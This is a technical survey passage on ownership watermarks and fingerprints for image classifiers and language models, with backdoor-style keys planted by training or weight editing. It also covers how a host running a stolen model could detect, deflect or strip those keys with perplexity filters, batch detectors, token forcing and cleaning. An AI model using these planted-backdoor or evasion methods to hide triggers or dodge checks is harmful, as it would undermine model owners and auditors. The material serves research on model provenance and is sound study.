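This result depends on the detectors, which were small. The marked classifier itself separates keys from ordinary photographs, because it labels the keys "ship" and the photographs something else. The pictures must therefore contain a signal that a network can learn, and the host has a network that has learned it. The better detector used the early layers of a classifier, and a host that trained more of those layers might do better. The host might also erase such a faint signal by running every picture through an autoencoder, without detecting anything. The evasion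 test by Li and colleagues covered only detection.

### Pictures the model already gets wrong

An owner can also leave the model unmarked and use the mistakes it already makes. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Queries, Representation & Detection*, call this the Anna Karenina Heuristic, after Tolstoy's remark that each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. The owner runs its model on labelled photographs, keeps the ones the model gets wrong, and sends them to the suspect service. If the service makes the same mistake, the photograph counts as a match.

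An exact copy of the model always repeats the mistake. For an unrelated model, Godinot and colleagues prove a lower limit on the chance that one such photograph fails to match:

$$P(\text{no match}) \geq \frac{\delta - (1-\alpha')}{1-\alpha}$$

Here *δ* is the share of all pictures on which the two models disagree, *α* is the accuracy of the owner's model and *α′* is the accuracy of the suspect. If both models are 90% accurate and disagree on 14% of pictures, a picture that the owner's model gets wrong has at least a 40% chance of clearing an innocent suspect, compared with 14% for a picture chosen at random. The true chance can be much higher than this minimum. For example, it is 80% if both models are wrong on the same 4% of pictures and give the same wrong label on half of those.

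Godinot and colleagues compared this heuristic with published methods on collections of stolen and unrelated image classifiers. They set each method to wrongly flag 5% of the unrelated models as stolen, then counted how many stolen models it detected. The heuristic matched the best existing methods on two test sets and beat them on a third, although most of those methods craft adversarial images.

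The owner loses no accuracy this way, and the queries are real photographs. To deflect them, the host would have to notice when the stolen model is wrong, and a host that could do that reliably would already have a better classifier. A host with several models could still override the mistake by majority vote.

However, this evidence is weaker than that from a trained-in key. As Godinot and colleagues point out, these fingerprints have no theoretical limit on wrongful accusations, so the owner has to measure how often unrelated models make the same mistakes. Hard pictures can fool many models in the same way. Some of the owner's "true" labels may also be wrong, in which case any good classifier will seem to share the mistake.

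### Ordinary questions with unlikely answers

A language model can begin its answer to a question in many acceptable ways, whereas a classifier has only one right label for a ship. An owner can therefore use an ordinary question as the key and choose an answer that is unusual but plausible. Perinucleus, the method in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, uses the model's own probabilities to choose such an answer. One of its keys is the question "What is the official language of Germany?", with the key answer "Deutsch".

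To choose an answer, the owner lists the possible first tokens in order of probability. The probabilities below are invented to show the procedure.

| First token | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| German | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| The | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| Deutsch | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| It | 0.04 | 0.91 |
| Germany | 0.03 | 0.94 |

The owner sets a threshold, usually 0.8, and skips tokens until the running total of their probabilities reaches it, which here rules out "German" and "The". The owner then picks at random from the next few tokens, usually three, which here are "Deutsch", "It" and "Germany". In practice the chosen answers had an average probability of 0.014 before training, so the owner has to raise their probability a great deal, but much less than for a random word.

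Benchmark scores barely changed for thresholds up to 0.9 and widths up to 10, then fell sharply because the answers became too unnatural. With a threshold of 0.8 and a width of three, the method put 24,576 keys into Llama-3.1-8B with little loss of utility. To limit the loss, the owner moves the weights three-quarters of the way back towards the original model after every training step. The owner also uses text generated by the original model for about a quarter of the training data, which helps preserve the model's normal behaviour.

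Sensible answers are weaker evidence because an innocent model may choose them too. With a width of three, an unrelated model gives the owner's randomly chosen answer with a probability of at most one in three on average, so the owner needs more keys to compensate. Chain-and-Hash's arbitrary answers, such as "Every", are stronger evidence, but the model has to be trained to give answers it would otherwise be unlikely to choose. Implicit Fingerprint's fluent sentences look more natural, but the owner has to judge whether a near match counts.

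### Forgetting, lost utility and accidental answers

Planting natural keys harms a model's performance more than planting garbled ones. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* reports an experiment that planted 1,024 keys, with random words as answers, in Llama-3.1-8B and varied the keys from ordinary English to strings of random tokens. The random strings lowered benchmark scores least, because they are nothing like customers' questions. Ordinary English lowered them more, and keys between the two extremes lowered them most, so an owner gains nothing by making a key only slightly odd.

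A model also forgets natural keys more easily, because further training mostly changes how it handles common words. Cui and colleagues measured this by training a Llama model on English instructions and recording the gradients, which show how strongly training pushes on each weight. The average gradient on the weights for words in ordinary English keys was 0.072, compared with 0.003 for words in mixed-language keys and 0.0002 for the tokens of garbled keys.

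The match rates after further training only partly follow this pattern. In *DNF*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained marked copies of Mistral-7B further on two sets of instructions. The garbled keys of Instructional Fingerprinting all survived, while the natural keys of Chain-and-Hash all disappeared. But when Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B in *KinGuard*, both kinds of key disappeared completely. An owner who chooses garbled keys for their durability may therefore end up with keys that are neither natural nor durable.

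The third drawback is accidental activation, when a customer's query sets off the key answer. Cui and colleagues cite a rate of roughly 60% from *From Construction to Injection* for English phrases of the kind *FPEdit* uses, when they appear at the end of a longer sentence. Each accidental activation gives a customer a baffling reply and may draw the host's attention to the key. A whole question, such as the one about thorns, is less likely to turn up by chance than a short phrase, although its paraphrases may still trigger the answer.

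### Stories, styles and suppressed answers

Several designs from 2026 are meant to avoid these drawbacks by using keys that read naturally but that customers have little reason to write. Zhenhua Xu is the lead author on three of them.

In Dual-Layer Nested Fingerprinting (DNF), a key query must be written in a certain style, such as program code or Shakespearean prose, and contain a particular cue, such as a variable renamed to "fp_D98904". The owner trains the model on queries with both features, only the style, only the cue, and neither. Only the queries with both are paired with the key answer, the odd phrase "I AM A LIVE". The owner can make new keys by following the same rule, so one leaked key does not exhaust the supply.

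Only 3 of 10,000 ordinary instructions triggered the key answer, but this test favours the scheme because most of those instructions were not written as code or in Shakespearean English. A better test would use a programming assistant that regularly receives code with renamed variables. The host could also search for variables beginning with "fp_", as it can for the word "FINGERPRINT", so an owner should choose plainer names.

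In KinGuard, the owner invents two families with six members in all, gives each person a job, character traits, habits and relatives, and trains the model on more than 300 short narratives about them. To check a service, the owner sends the first half of a narrative and counts the word sequences that the service's continuation shares with the real second half. The check has no fixed answer, so the host has no particular phrase to look for.

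KinGuard's score is an AUC that compares the model's continuations of the secret stories with its continuations of other texts. An unmarked Llama-2 model scored 55%, close to the 50% expected by chance. After further training on three sets of instructions, the marked Llama-2 model scored 69%, 98% and 62%. A score of 62% is weak evidence, but it can look as if most keys survived because the researchers set these scores beside the match rates of other schemes, which start near zero for an unmarked model. The scores on Qwen2.5-7B held up much better, at 92% or above.

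*ForgetMark* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual method by training the model *not* to answer. GPT-4 writes 500 plain questions with specific answers, and the owner keeps the 100 that its model answers most consistently. Training then suppresses those answers while preserving the model's other behaviour. A key counts as a match when the service's reply shares almost no wording with the suppressed answer.

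Under this check, refusing a key query or returning nonsense counts as a match, so deflection works against the host. But an innocent service that refuses such questions, or runs a model that never learned the answers, would also match. The researchers chose their thresholds on unrelated models so that almost no wrongful accusations occurred, but they did not include services that refuse questions in that calibration. A host could also send suspicious questions to a second model, which might answer enough of them correctly to clear the host. The mark also fades with further training. The match rate judged from replies alone was 82% after 1,000 steps and 18% after 20,000.

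The perplexity scores of the three designs are low, as the table shows. Each column uses a different model to do the scoring.

| Keys | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| ProFLingo | 11,249 | 5,296 |
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 1,048 | 245 |
| DNF, Shakespearean | 276 | Not reported |
| Chain-and-Hash | 86 | 168 |
| DNF, code | 39 | Not reported |
| ForgetMark | 26 | 56 |
| KinGuard | 15 | 33 |

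The gap between Instructional Fingerprinting and Chain-and-Hash is twelvefold under Llama-3 and less than twofold under GPT-2, so a host's choice of scorer matters as much as the key. Because the three papers do not score ordinary customer prompts alongside the keys, it is hard to say what threshold would catch the Shakespearean keys. Cui and colleagues' figure of about 90 for ordinary English instructions comes from another scorer.

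A low score also shows only that the text is predictable, not that customers send such text. The first half of a biography, with no question attached, reads smoothly but is an unusual thing to send a chatbot, and a few dozen about the same six people would be even more unusual. An owner could make KinGuard's keys more plausible by wording them as requests to continue a story, provided the marked model still responds to that wording.

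### Mixed languages

A key can pass a perplexity filter if a model finds it predictable, and customers are unlikely to trigger it by accident if people rarely type such text. *From Construction to Injection* combines these properties by using keys that mix languages within a sentence. The owner translates randomly chosen words of an English sentence into other languages, producing many variants. The owner then discards those that mix too little, since a customer might write them, and keeps the remaining variant with the lowest perplexity.

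Cui and colleagues refined this method. They start with a sentence in one of their twelve languages and replace noun phrases with equivalents from other languages, choosing replacements that use few tokens and have meanings clearly distinct from those of other words. They also borrow grammar from a second language, such as its word order or suffixes. Their keys had an average perplexity of 96, down from 104 with the earlier method, and none scored above 102.

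To hide the keys from language identifiers, Cui and colleagues put each one inside a question about the culture of the main language. This also raised the match rate from 97.9% to 100% and stopped accidental answers, which had occurred for 0.3% of ordinary questions in the same languages.

Both schemes insert keys by editing selected weights. *From Construction to Injection* gives each key several acceptable answers, so the owner can still get a match if later training weakens one of them. In its tests of model changes, at least 75% of keys remained on average. Each extra answer also gives an unrelated model another chance to match, so the owner has to choose answers that such models would not give.

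Mixed-language keys can still fail when the host prunes the model. On Qwen3.5-9B, the match rate for Cui and colleagues' keys was 99.6% at first, 87.8% after further training on English instructions, and 17% after pruning 40% of the weights. The match rate for English keys that *FPEdit* inserted in the same model was 94.7% at first, 78.0% after the same training, and 8.3% after the same pruning. Each method used its own keys, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from mixing languages and how much from a better editing method.

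Cui and colleagues argue that these keys last because training in English and Chinese leaves words from less common languages almost untouched. That explanation fits a host that serves English speakers, but retraining the model for customers in India or Brazil would affect words the owner chose, since the twelve languages include Hindi and Portuguese.

### A whole language as the key

In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) let any question on a chosen subject, or in a chosen language such as French, serve as a key query, instead of using individual keys. The owner looks for green tokens in the answers. This is evidently the scheme that Nasery and colleagues attacked under the name Domain-Specific Watermarks, since the conclusion of Gloaguen and Staab's paper still uses that phrase.

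The owner keeps an untouched copy of the model as a teacher. On French text, the marked model learns to match the teacher's probabilities with the green tokens boosted. On all other text, it learns to match the teacher's unchanged probabilities and is penalized whenever it gives a token more probability than the teacher does. To check a suspect model, the owner sends it 1,000 French questions, joins the answers of up to 200 tokens each, and counts the green tokens. The check costs about 20 cents at GPT-5 prices.

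The check does not depend on the exact wording of any question, and a query is still in French after the host paraphrases it or adds its own instructions. Gloaguen and colleagues detected the mark in all five repeated checks on each of three models after further training, compression, pruning and translation of the answers. They also detected it after the host had trained the model on French conversations or told it to reply in English. In the same tests, Perinucleus keys failed the check after 17 of 18 rounds of further training. In the Perinucleus researchers' own tests, more than 97% of keys survived such training, so the results probably depend heavily on how the owner inserts the keys and on the threshold for a pass.

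To test whether a host could spot the queries, Gloaguen and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a mix of key queries and ordinary instructions and asked it to pick out the keys. It wrongly flagged under 3% of the ordinary instructions. It caught the garbled keys of Instructional Fingerprinting but none of the French or Perinucleus questions. It did flag a small share of the answers from those last two schemes.

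The judge looked at one query at a time, but a real host could look for patterns across its whole log, which would make the owner's queries easier to detect. A thousand French questions would go unnoticed at a service with many French customers but stand out at one that sells an English programming assistant. The owner has to choose the subject before releasing the model, without knowing who will steal it or who the thief's customers will be. Gloaguen and colleagues advise choosing a subject that is narrow enough that the host cannot guess it and on which the model's answers vary a lot, since the watermark signal is carried by choices the model could have made differently. A subject common among many kinds of customer would be the hardest to spot in the host's log, but the watermark would then damage the model's writing on more queries.

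That damage is the main drawback. On a French benchmark, accuracy fell by one to three percentage points across the three models, but Hwang and colleagues found that the quality of French stories fell much more.

Few schemes assume that the thief controls everything between the query and the answer. Xiong and colleagues designed *iSeal* for such a thief, but its hexadecimal queries are easy to spot. The queries for a whole-language mark are harder to spot, and the mark survives paraphrased answers because its evidence is spread over thousands of words.

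### Which screening each kind of key withstands

The table compares the main choices with the screening a host might use. Entries marked "untested" follow from how the scheme works, not from an experiment.

| Kind of key | Screening it withstands | Screening that may catch or defeat it | Main cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph, changed label | Tests of the picture itself; autoencoder tests in most cases | Search of published training pictures (untested) | Needs exponential weighting to survive pruning |
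| Photograph with a hidden logo | Small detectors trained on the same kind of key | Stronger detectors; cleaning every picture (untested) | Up to about 0.66 points of accuracy |
| Photograph the model already gets wrong | Tests of the picture itself (untested) | Votes among several models (untested) | Other models may share the mistake |
| Ordinary question, unlikely answer | Perplexity filters; an AI judge, for Perinucleus | Blocking answers the model is too sure of | Further training may erase it |
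| Invented family stories | Perplexity filters | Repeated names in the log (untested) | Weak evidence after some retraining |
| Style plus hidden cue | Perplexity filters, for the code version | Search for odd variable names (untested) | One fixed, conspicuous answer |
| Question with a suppressed answer | Perplexity filters; refusals | A second model that answers it (untested) | Fades with retraining; may accuse services that refuse |
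| Mixed languages inside a question | Perplexity filters; language identifiers | Language identifiers, if the owner sends the key alone | Lost to heavy pruning |
| Any question in one language | An AI judge; paraphrasing and translation | Blocking the language; counting its share of traffic (untested) | Worse writing in that language |
| Encrypted text | Editing of answers | Perplexity filters (untested) | Queries are conspicuous |

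## Testing whether keys can be told apart from ordinary queries

Watermark designers usually say that their keys pass for ordinary queries, but their evidence varies widely. Some report an average perplexity, others an AUC, and a few only argue from how they made the keys. Nasery and colleagues note that the field has no standard measure of stealth. Cryptographers use a guessing game as their standard measure, and an owner can run a practical version of it before marking a model.

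### The distinguishing game

In the game, a sender tosses a fair coin to decide whether to send a detector an ordinary query from the service's traffic or a key query. The detector receives only the query and has to guess which kind it is. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) defines the detector's advantage as γ, where ½ + γ is the detector's chance of guessing right. Blind guessing has an advantage of 0, and a detector that is never wrong has an advantage of ½.

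If the detector catches a share *d* of the keys and raises false alarms on a share *a* of ordinary queries, it guesses right with probability ½*d* + ½(1 − *a*), so

$$\gamma = \frac{d - a}{2}$$

Catching 14% of the keys with a 5% false-alarm rate gives an advantage of 0.045, and so does catching 9% with no false alarms. A host would much prefer the second result because hosts handle thousands of ordinary queries for every key. An owner should therefore look at the detection rate *d* and the false-alarm rate *a* separately.

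Formally, keys are indistinguishable from ordinary queries if no detector limited to a given amount of computation can beat random guessing by more than a small margin. An experiment can prove that keys are detectable by finding a detector that works. But it can't try every detector, so one detector's failure is little evidence that a better one would also fail.

### From single keys to batches

An owner sends many keys, so a host can judge them together. In the batch version of the game, the sender submits either *q* keys or *q* ordinary queries. A detector that does no better than chance on single keys may still easily recognize a batch of them.

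Suppose customers send photographs of ten classes equally often. The owner picks one class at random, takes 20 unaltered photographs of it, and trains the model to mislabel them. A detector that looks only at the class of a single photograph has an advantage of 0, because every class is equally likely whether or not the photograph is a key. A detector that receives all 20 together can flag them because they share a class. Twenty ordinary photographs would all show the same class with probability 10 × (1/10)<sup>20</sup>, or 10<sup>−19</sup>, so this detector's advantage is almost ½. The owner could have prevented this by drawing photographs from all ten classes.

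A host can also combine the faint signals in single keys by adding up the scores of each customer's queries. The table assumes that the host does this with a detector whose AUC is 0.65, the best that Li and Zhang reached against their hidden logo. It also assumes that the scores follow bell curves of equal width and are independent from one query to the next.

| Queries from one customer | Batches of keys caught at 5% false alarms | Batches of keys caught at 1% false alarms |
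|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 4% |
| 5 | 34% | 13% |
| 20 | 79% | 54% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 99.9% |

A false alarm means that the host suspects an innocent customer. The owner can make detection harder by mixing the keys with ordinary queries. If an account sends 20 keys among 180 ordinary queries, this detector catches it 19% of the time at a 5% false alarm rate, compared with 79% if it sends only the keys.

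Measured rates for the LLMPrint keys show the same effect. The perplexity filter that Hu and colleagues tried stops only 19% of the keys, but it stops at least one in a set of ten about 88% of the time, compared with about 1% for ten ordinary exam questions. A full check uses about 300 prompts, of which the filter would stop about 58. A host that blocks any account after its first few refusals would defeat the check, even though most of the keys pass. Real traffic would probably trigger the filter more often than exam questions do, so the host would need to wait for several refusals, but it could do that and still block the owner before the check finished.

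A host that uses a batch detector must answer the early queries before it has seen the later ones. If the host needs 15 queries to be sure they are keys, an owner who sends 20 will already have answers to most of them. A test should therefore record how many keys the detector receives before it flags them.

### How to run the test

The owner needs ordinary queries that resemble the suspect service's traffic. For a chatbot, the owner can use its own logs or a public collection such as WildChat, which Nasery and colleagues used to set their filter. For a programming assistant, the owner needs code and error messages. The sample must be large because a host will want very few false alarms. If a detector flags none of 3,000 ordinary queries, the owner can be about 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. By the same rule, a detector that misses all 100 keys in a test may still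 catch up to about 3% of keys.

The test should assume that the host knows everything except the owner's secret. A host can rerun a published method, so the owner should generate thousands of new keys with it, train the detector on some and test it on others. If the method uses a secret network, as the hidden logo does, the owner should retrain that network from a new random start and use it to make the training keys. The owner should also train a detector on keys from the real network, to find out what happens if that network leaks.

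An owner should test keys against more than one detector, because Li and Zhang's two detectors got different results against the hidden logo. The host has access to the marked model's features, so the owner should train detectors on those features, from both early and late layers. For text, the owner should add a perplexity filter, a language identifier and a strong language model that judges each query. The owner should run each detector on single queries and on batches of the size it plans to send.

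The host sees the model's answers as well as the queries, so the test should give detectors both, along with the answer probabilities, which can reveal a key through overconfidence. The owner should also check whether the model gives key answers when nobody sends a key. Xu and colleagues tested DNF with a probe called token forcing, which feeds the model a single token, either alone, after a start-of-text marker, or inside the standard chat format, and looks for a known key answer in the output. The probe exposed the marks of Instructional Fingerprinting every time and those of Chain-and-Hash half the time, but never those of DNF. A host does not know the key answers, so it would have to look for strange phrases that keep turning up, which is harder.

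Token forcing is also a poor test for some schemes. Xu and colleagues report that it never detected KinGuard, but KinGuard has no fixed answer for it to find. A fairer test would check whether a detector can tell the model's continuations of KinGuard's secret stories from the same model's continuations of other stories.

The test should report the share of keys each detector catches at each batch size, at false-alarm rates a host could tolerate, such as 0.1% and 1%. The best detector's share is the one that matters.

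### What a mean perplexity or an AUC leaves open

Xu and colleagues judge the queries of both KinGuard and DNF by their average perplexity, and treat a lower average as stealthier. An average does not tell the owner how many keys a host can catch. In Cui and colleagues' measurements, ordinary English instructions averaged a perplexity of about 90 with a wide spread. Consider three sets of 100 keys that also average 90:

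| Scores of the 100 keys | What the host can do |
|---|---|
| Spread out just like ordinary prompts | Nothing, using perplexity alone |
| 80 keys at 40 and 20 keys at 290 | Catch 20 keys with a threshold of 250 |
| All between 85 and 95 | Catch every key by flagging that band |

If 5% of ordinary prompts score between 85 and 95, flagging that range gives the host a 5% false alarm rate, and hardly any false alarms if it judges a batch of 20 keys together. A very low score can also give a key away. KinGuard's average of 14.57 is the best in its comparison, but if customers' prompts rarely score that low under the same model, the host can flag text that is too predictable.

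An AUC near 0.65 is just as ambiguous. The bell-curve detector in the table above has that AUC, and so does a detector that identifies 30% of the keys with certainty and ranks the other 70% at random, because 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65.

| False-alarm rate | Keys caught, bell curves | Keys caught, 30% recognised with certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 30% |
| 1% | 4% | 31% |
| 5% | 14% | 34% |

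If a ten-class service gives flagged queries a random label, the detector that recognises 30% of the keys with certainty cuts the match rate to about 73%, which fails a check that requires 80%. The bell-curve detector, at 1% false alarms, leaves the match rate at about 97%. In a batch of 20 keys, the 30% detector also has a 99.9% chance of recognising at least one. Li and Zhang concede that a host could detect a small number of their keys. A small number may be enough to identify the account that sends them.

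### Noticing an abnormal answer

Even if a key query looks ordinary, its answer must be one that an unmarked model would rarely give. A host that can work out the normal answer can compare it with the stolen model's answer and treat a mismatch as a sign that the query is a key.

Let *p* be the chance that an unmarked model gives the key answer. A host who compares the stolen model with an unmarked one sees their answers differ on a share 1 − *p* of the keys. The owner wants a low *p* because it makes each match stronger evidence, but it also gives the host more mismatches to notice.

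The host can't identify keys from disagreement alone, because the two models also disagree on ordinary queries. Suppose the stolen classifier is right 95% of the time and the host's own classifier 85% of the time, so they disagree on at least 10% of customers' pictures. If the host returned its own classifier's label at every disagreement, its answers would always match that classifier's, and the stolen model would add nothing. The host therefore needs to pick out the disagreements that come from keys. It could act only on disagreements where the stolen model is nearly certain of its answer, or it could count disagreements by customer. If the models disagree on 15% of ordinary pictures, five disagreements in a row happen by chance less than once in 10,000 tries.

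A host without a second model can approximate the normal answer by running the stolen model on a cleaned copy of the query. Namba and Sakuma's divergence test does this with an autoencoder, and a host can also apply the test to Namba and Sakuma's own label-changed keys. The table shows the calculation for a photograph of a ship that the model has learned to label "frog", using only these two classes to keep the arithmetic short.

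| Query | Answer to the original | Answer to the reconstruction | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ship | 98% ship, 2% frog | 95% ship, 5% frog | 0.003 |
| Key, if the answer reverts | 2% ship, 98% frog | 95% ship, 5% frog | 0.54 |
| Key, if the answer survives | 2% ship, 98% frog | 5% ship, 95% frog | 0.003 |

The maximum is 0.69, so the test would almost certainly detect a key whose answer reverts after cleaning. It cannot detect a key whose answer stays the same, but cleaning does not stop that key from working either.

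Namba and Sakuma report an AUC of 1 for label-changed keys but no detection rate, so many answers could have been reverted despite that AUC.

The results for keys made of pure random noise, which the model also memorises one by one, suggest that a key's abnormal answer stands out only where the model's ordinary answers are stable. On the 100-class photographs, reconstruction changed the model's answer to every noise key, yet the divergence test flagged only 10% of them. On the ten-class photographs, reconstruction changed 77% of the answers and the test flagged 66% of the keys. The 100-class model is right only about two-thirds of the time, so reconstruction probably changes many of its ordinary answers too, which raises the threshold for flagging a key.

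Running the attack on the label-changed models also lowered the host's accuracy, by up to 4.6 points on the 100-class photographs and 7.3 on handwritten digits. An owner can check how detectable its label-changed keys are by computing the divergence for each key and for a few thousand ordinary photographs. It can then replace the keys that score above, say, the 95th percentile of the ordinary photographs. The remaining keys will also tend to survive cleaning.

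### A watermark, a defence or a transferable attack

Whether a host can find the normal answer depends on how much it can compute, and Głuch and colleagues built a theory around that limit. They consider tasks in which each query has two possible answers, one of them correct, and they measure a party's computing power by the number of logic gates its circuit may use. The owner trains a classifier and prepares a batch of queries. The host receives the whole batch and the classifier, including its weights, and returns its answers. The owner's scheme counts as a watermark if it meets four conditions, where ε is a small error rate such as 1%.

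| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Correctness | The classifier is wrong on at most a share ε of ordinary queries |
| Uniqueness | Somebody who trains a model from scratch, with the owner's budget, can answer the batch with an error rate of at most 2ε |
| Unremovability | Every host within a smaller budget has an error rate above 2ε on the batch |
| Undetectability | No host within that smaller budget can reliably tell the batch from the same number of ordinary queries |

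This definition leaves out the key answers. The owner recognises a stolen model by its wrong answers to key queries, and the host evades the check by giving the correct answers, which are the normal answers in the previous argument. The definition also favours the host in one respect, because it lets the host see the whole batch before answering, while a real service must answer each query before it sees the rest.

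Głuch and colleagues prove that every learnable task of this kind allows at least one of three things: a watermark as defined above, an adversarial defence, or a transferable attack. An adversarial defence is a classifier with an alarm that stays silent on ordinary batches. If somebody who has studied the classifier sends it a hostile batch, either the alarm goes off or the classifier makes few mistakes. A host with such a defence can tell when somebody is testing it. A transferable attack is a batch that looks ordinary but that everybody within the budget gets wrong. An owner cannot use it as evidence, because an innocent service would get the batch wrong too.

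The proof sets up a contest in which the owner and the host can each choose any possible program. The host scores by answering the batch correctly or noticing the test, and must not flag ordinary queries. By a theorem of John von Neumann, the contest has a fixed value when both sides play as well as they can. If the value is high, the host's best strategy yields a defence. If it is low, the owner's best strategy yields a batch that beats the host. That batch is a watermark if somebody with the owner's budget can answer it and a transferable attack if nobody can.

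The best strategies are random mixtures of many programs, and storing them all takes about the square of the resources one program needs. Głuch and colleagues therefore suggest a rule of thumb for defenders: if an attacker can use *T* operations, *T*² operations are enough to build a defence whenever one exists. The theorem's watermark has the same gap. It works against hosts whose computing budgets grow more slowly than the computation needed to train a model honestly, but the owner may need roughly the square of that computation. For a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, the square is 10<sup>48</sup>, which nobody can run. A watermark that needs less computation may exist, but the theorem does not guarantee one.

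The guarantee is also weak, since it allows the host to evade the check with a probability of up to 19/24, or 79%. The watermark counts as "undetectable" even if the detection rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by as much as 19/48, so a detector can catch 44% of key batches with 5% false alarms. The proof needs only some gap between innocent and guilty parties, but an owner would need a much larger one.

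Głuch and colleagues show that a host with a moderate budget can build a defence against any attacker, even one with unlimited computing power, if the task has a limited VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the allowed rules can label in every possible way. They also construct a task with VC dimension *d* that allows a watermark with about 1/ε keys against hosts limited to *d*/100 gates. With *d* = 10,000 and ε = 1%, the watermark has roughly 100 keys and the host has 100 gates, far too few to read the 10,000 or so examples it would need to learn the task. The same task allows both a watermark and a defence, depending on the host's budget.

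The example of a transferable attack uses encryption. The task is to say which side of a line through a circle a point is on, and half of the ordinary queries are encrypted in a way that allows computing on them without decrypting them. The attacker learns roughly where the line is and sends encrypted points very close to it. Others get many of these points wrong unless they learn the line much more precisely, and they cannot tell that the points are unusually hard.

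The theorem does not cover language models, since a question can have many acceptable answers, and Głuch and colleagues discuss such tasks only as a possible extension. For image classifiers, the theorem does not show which of the three possibilities holds. In their overview of earlier schemes, Głuch and colleagues describe the undetectability of Zhang and Adi's stamped and abstract keys as "observed empirically", but the detectors built by Li and Zhang and by Lee and colleagues contradict this.

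### Backdoors that hide in the model

Cryptography offers a stronger kind of hiding. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, show two ways to plant a backdoor so that no efficient algorithm can tell the model from an honestly trained one. This guarantee assumes that the algorithm receives the model, or only its answers, but no key queries. It therefore does not cover a host, which receives both the model and the queries.

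One construction uses digital signatures. The trainer keeps a secret signing key and builds the matching public verification key into the model. In an example from Goldwasser and colleagues, the trainer changes the last few digits of the amount requested in a loan application. If those digits contain a valid signature of the rest of the application, a separate checking routine overrides the classifier's decision. Without the signing key, nobody can find an input on which the altered model differs from the original, even with all the weights.

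This protects the backdoor from customers and outside auditors, but not from the host. The host has the verification key, so it can run the checking routine on every query and recognise all the watermark keys with practically no false alarms. It can also delete the routine. The owner does gain non-replicability, meaning that a host that has seen many watermark keys still cannot make a new one.

*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) proposes the same construction as an ownership watermark, with the checking routine as a separate circuit in parallel with the classifier. It claims undetectability only against someone who can query the model but not see inside it. It presents the separate circuit as an advantage because changes to the classifier cannot damage the mark. But a host can also remove the circuit without damaging the classifier.

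Goldwasser and colleagues' other construction hides the backdoor even from somebody with all the weights and the training data. It applies to a network with one hidden layer, whose first set of weights is random and stays fixed during training. The trainer replaces these weights with others that contain a secret pattern, and finding the pattern would require solving a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is hard. The trainer can turn any input into a key by adding the pattern to it.

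Goldwasser and colleagues' proof covers the model but not the queries. Every key contains the same added pattern, so a batch of keys shares a feature that ordinary queries lack. They point out that anyone who has seen one key can make others. They leave open whether a backdoor can be both undetectable to someone with the weights and impossible to copy. They also do not show that their backdoor survives further training.

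Neither construction makes the keys resemble ordinary traffic. For the altered model to behave like the original on ordinary queries, customers must almost never send an input that triggers the backdoor. A host can sometimes disable the backdoor without detecting any keys, by averaging the model's answers over several noisy copies of each query. This works if the noise is larger than the change that turns an input into a key, though more noise also makes the answers worse for customers. An owner who expects this defense can make a larger change, but that is easier to see.

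Most owners plant keys by adding labelled examples to the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that this method cannot hide a rule for recognising triggers the way a signature scheme hides its signing key. If a training procedure can teach a model to recognise triggers from a given number of labelled examples, anyone with the same number of similar examples can run the procedure and get a detector. The owner cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

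Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using rules that depend on a secret. When the secret was a single position in the text, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. Both stayed at chance when recovering the secret required solving a hard cryptographic problem.

For an ownership check, this means that a host with enough labelled keys could learn a general rule, such as DNF's pairing of a style with a hidden cue. The proof assumes that the host has those keys, which is a large assumption if the owner has kept them secret. The result adds little for a fixed list of memorised photographs, because a host with labelled copies of them already has the list. Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions avoid Kaneko's limit because they work through the weights or the random numbers used in training.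 An owner controls both, but neither construction comes with a proof that a host holding the model cannot recognise the keys.

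## How many queries a check needs, and how to read its result

A capable host will detect some keys even if they look like ordinary queries, but the owner can make up for this by sending more. A host that catches nine keys in ten still lets one through, and a few key answers are strong evidence if an innocent service would hardly ever give them. The number of queries needed depends on the share of keys the host catches, how it replies to those it catches, and how often an innocent service gives the key answers by chance.

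### The match rate that deflection leaves

As before, *d* is the share of keys the host catches and *L* is the number of classes. Let *w* be the share of the other keys to which the stolen model still gives the key answer. It is usually a little under 1, because pruning or further training since the theft may have erased some keys. If the host gives each caught key a random label, the owner can expect a match rate of

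$$m = (1-d)\,w + \frac{d}{L}$$

Suppose the host detects 90% of the keys, *w* is 0.95 and there are ten classes. Out of 100 keys, ten go undetected and produce 9.5 matches on average. The other 90 get random labels, and on average nine of those match by chance. The owner sees about 18.5 matches, and an owner who expects a match rate close to 100% will conclude that the service isn't running the stolen model.

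The better comparison is with an innocent service. If the keys are abstract pictures, an innocent ten-class model matches about 10 of 100 keys. It reaches 20 matches about twice in 1,000 checks and 21 less than once in 1,000. The deflecting host averages 18.5 matches and reaches 21 only about 30% of the time, so a check with 100 keys is inconclusive.

A check with 1,000 keys can reliably tell the deflecting host from an innocent model. The deflecting host produces about 185 matches and an innocent model about 100. An innocent model would reach roughly 130 matches by chance in about 1 in 1,000 checks, and the deflecting host falls short of 130 less than once in 100,000 checks.

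A more careful host checks the stolen model's answer to each caught key and returns a different label. The term *d*/*L* then disappears, and the owner sees 9.5 matches in 100, close to the 10 that an innocent model gives on abstract pictures. Sending 1,000 keys hardly helps, because it gives 95 matches, compared with 100 from an innocent model. The owner would need about 100,000 keys to tell the two rates apart.

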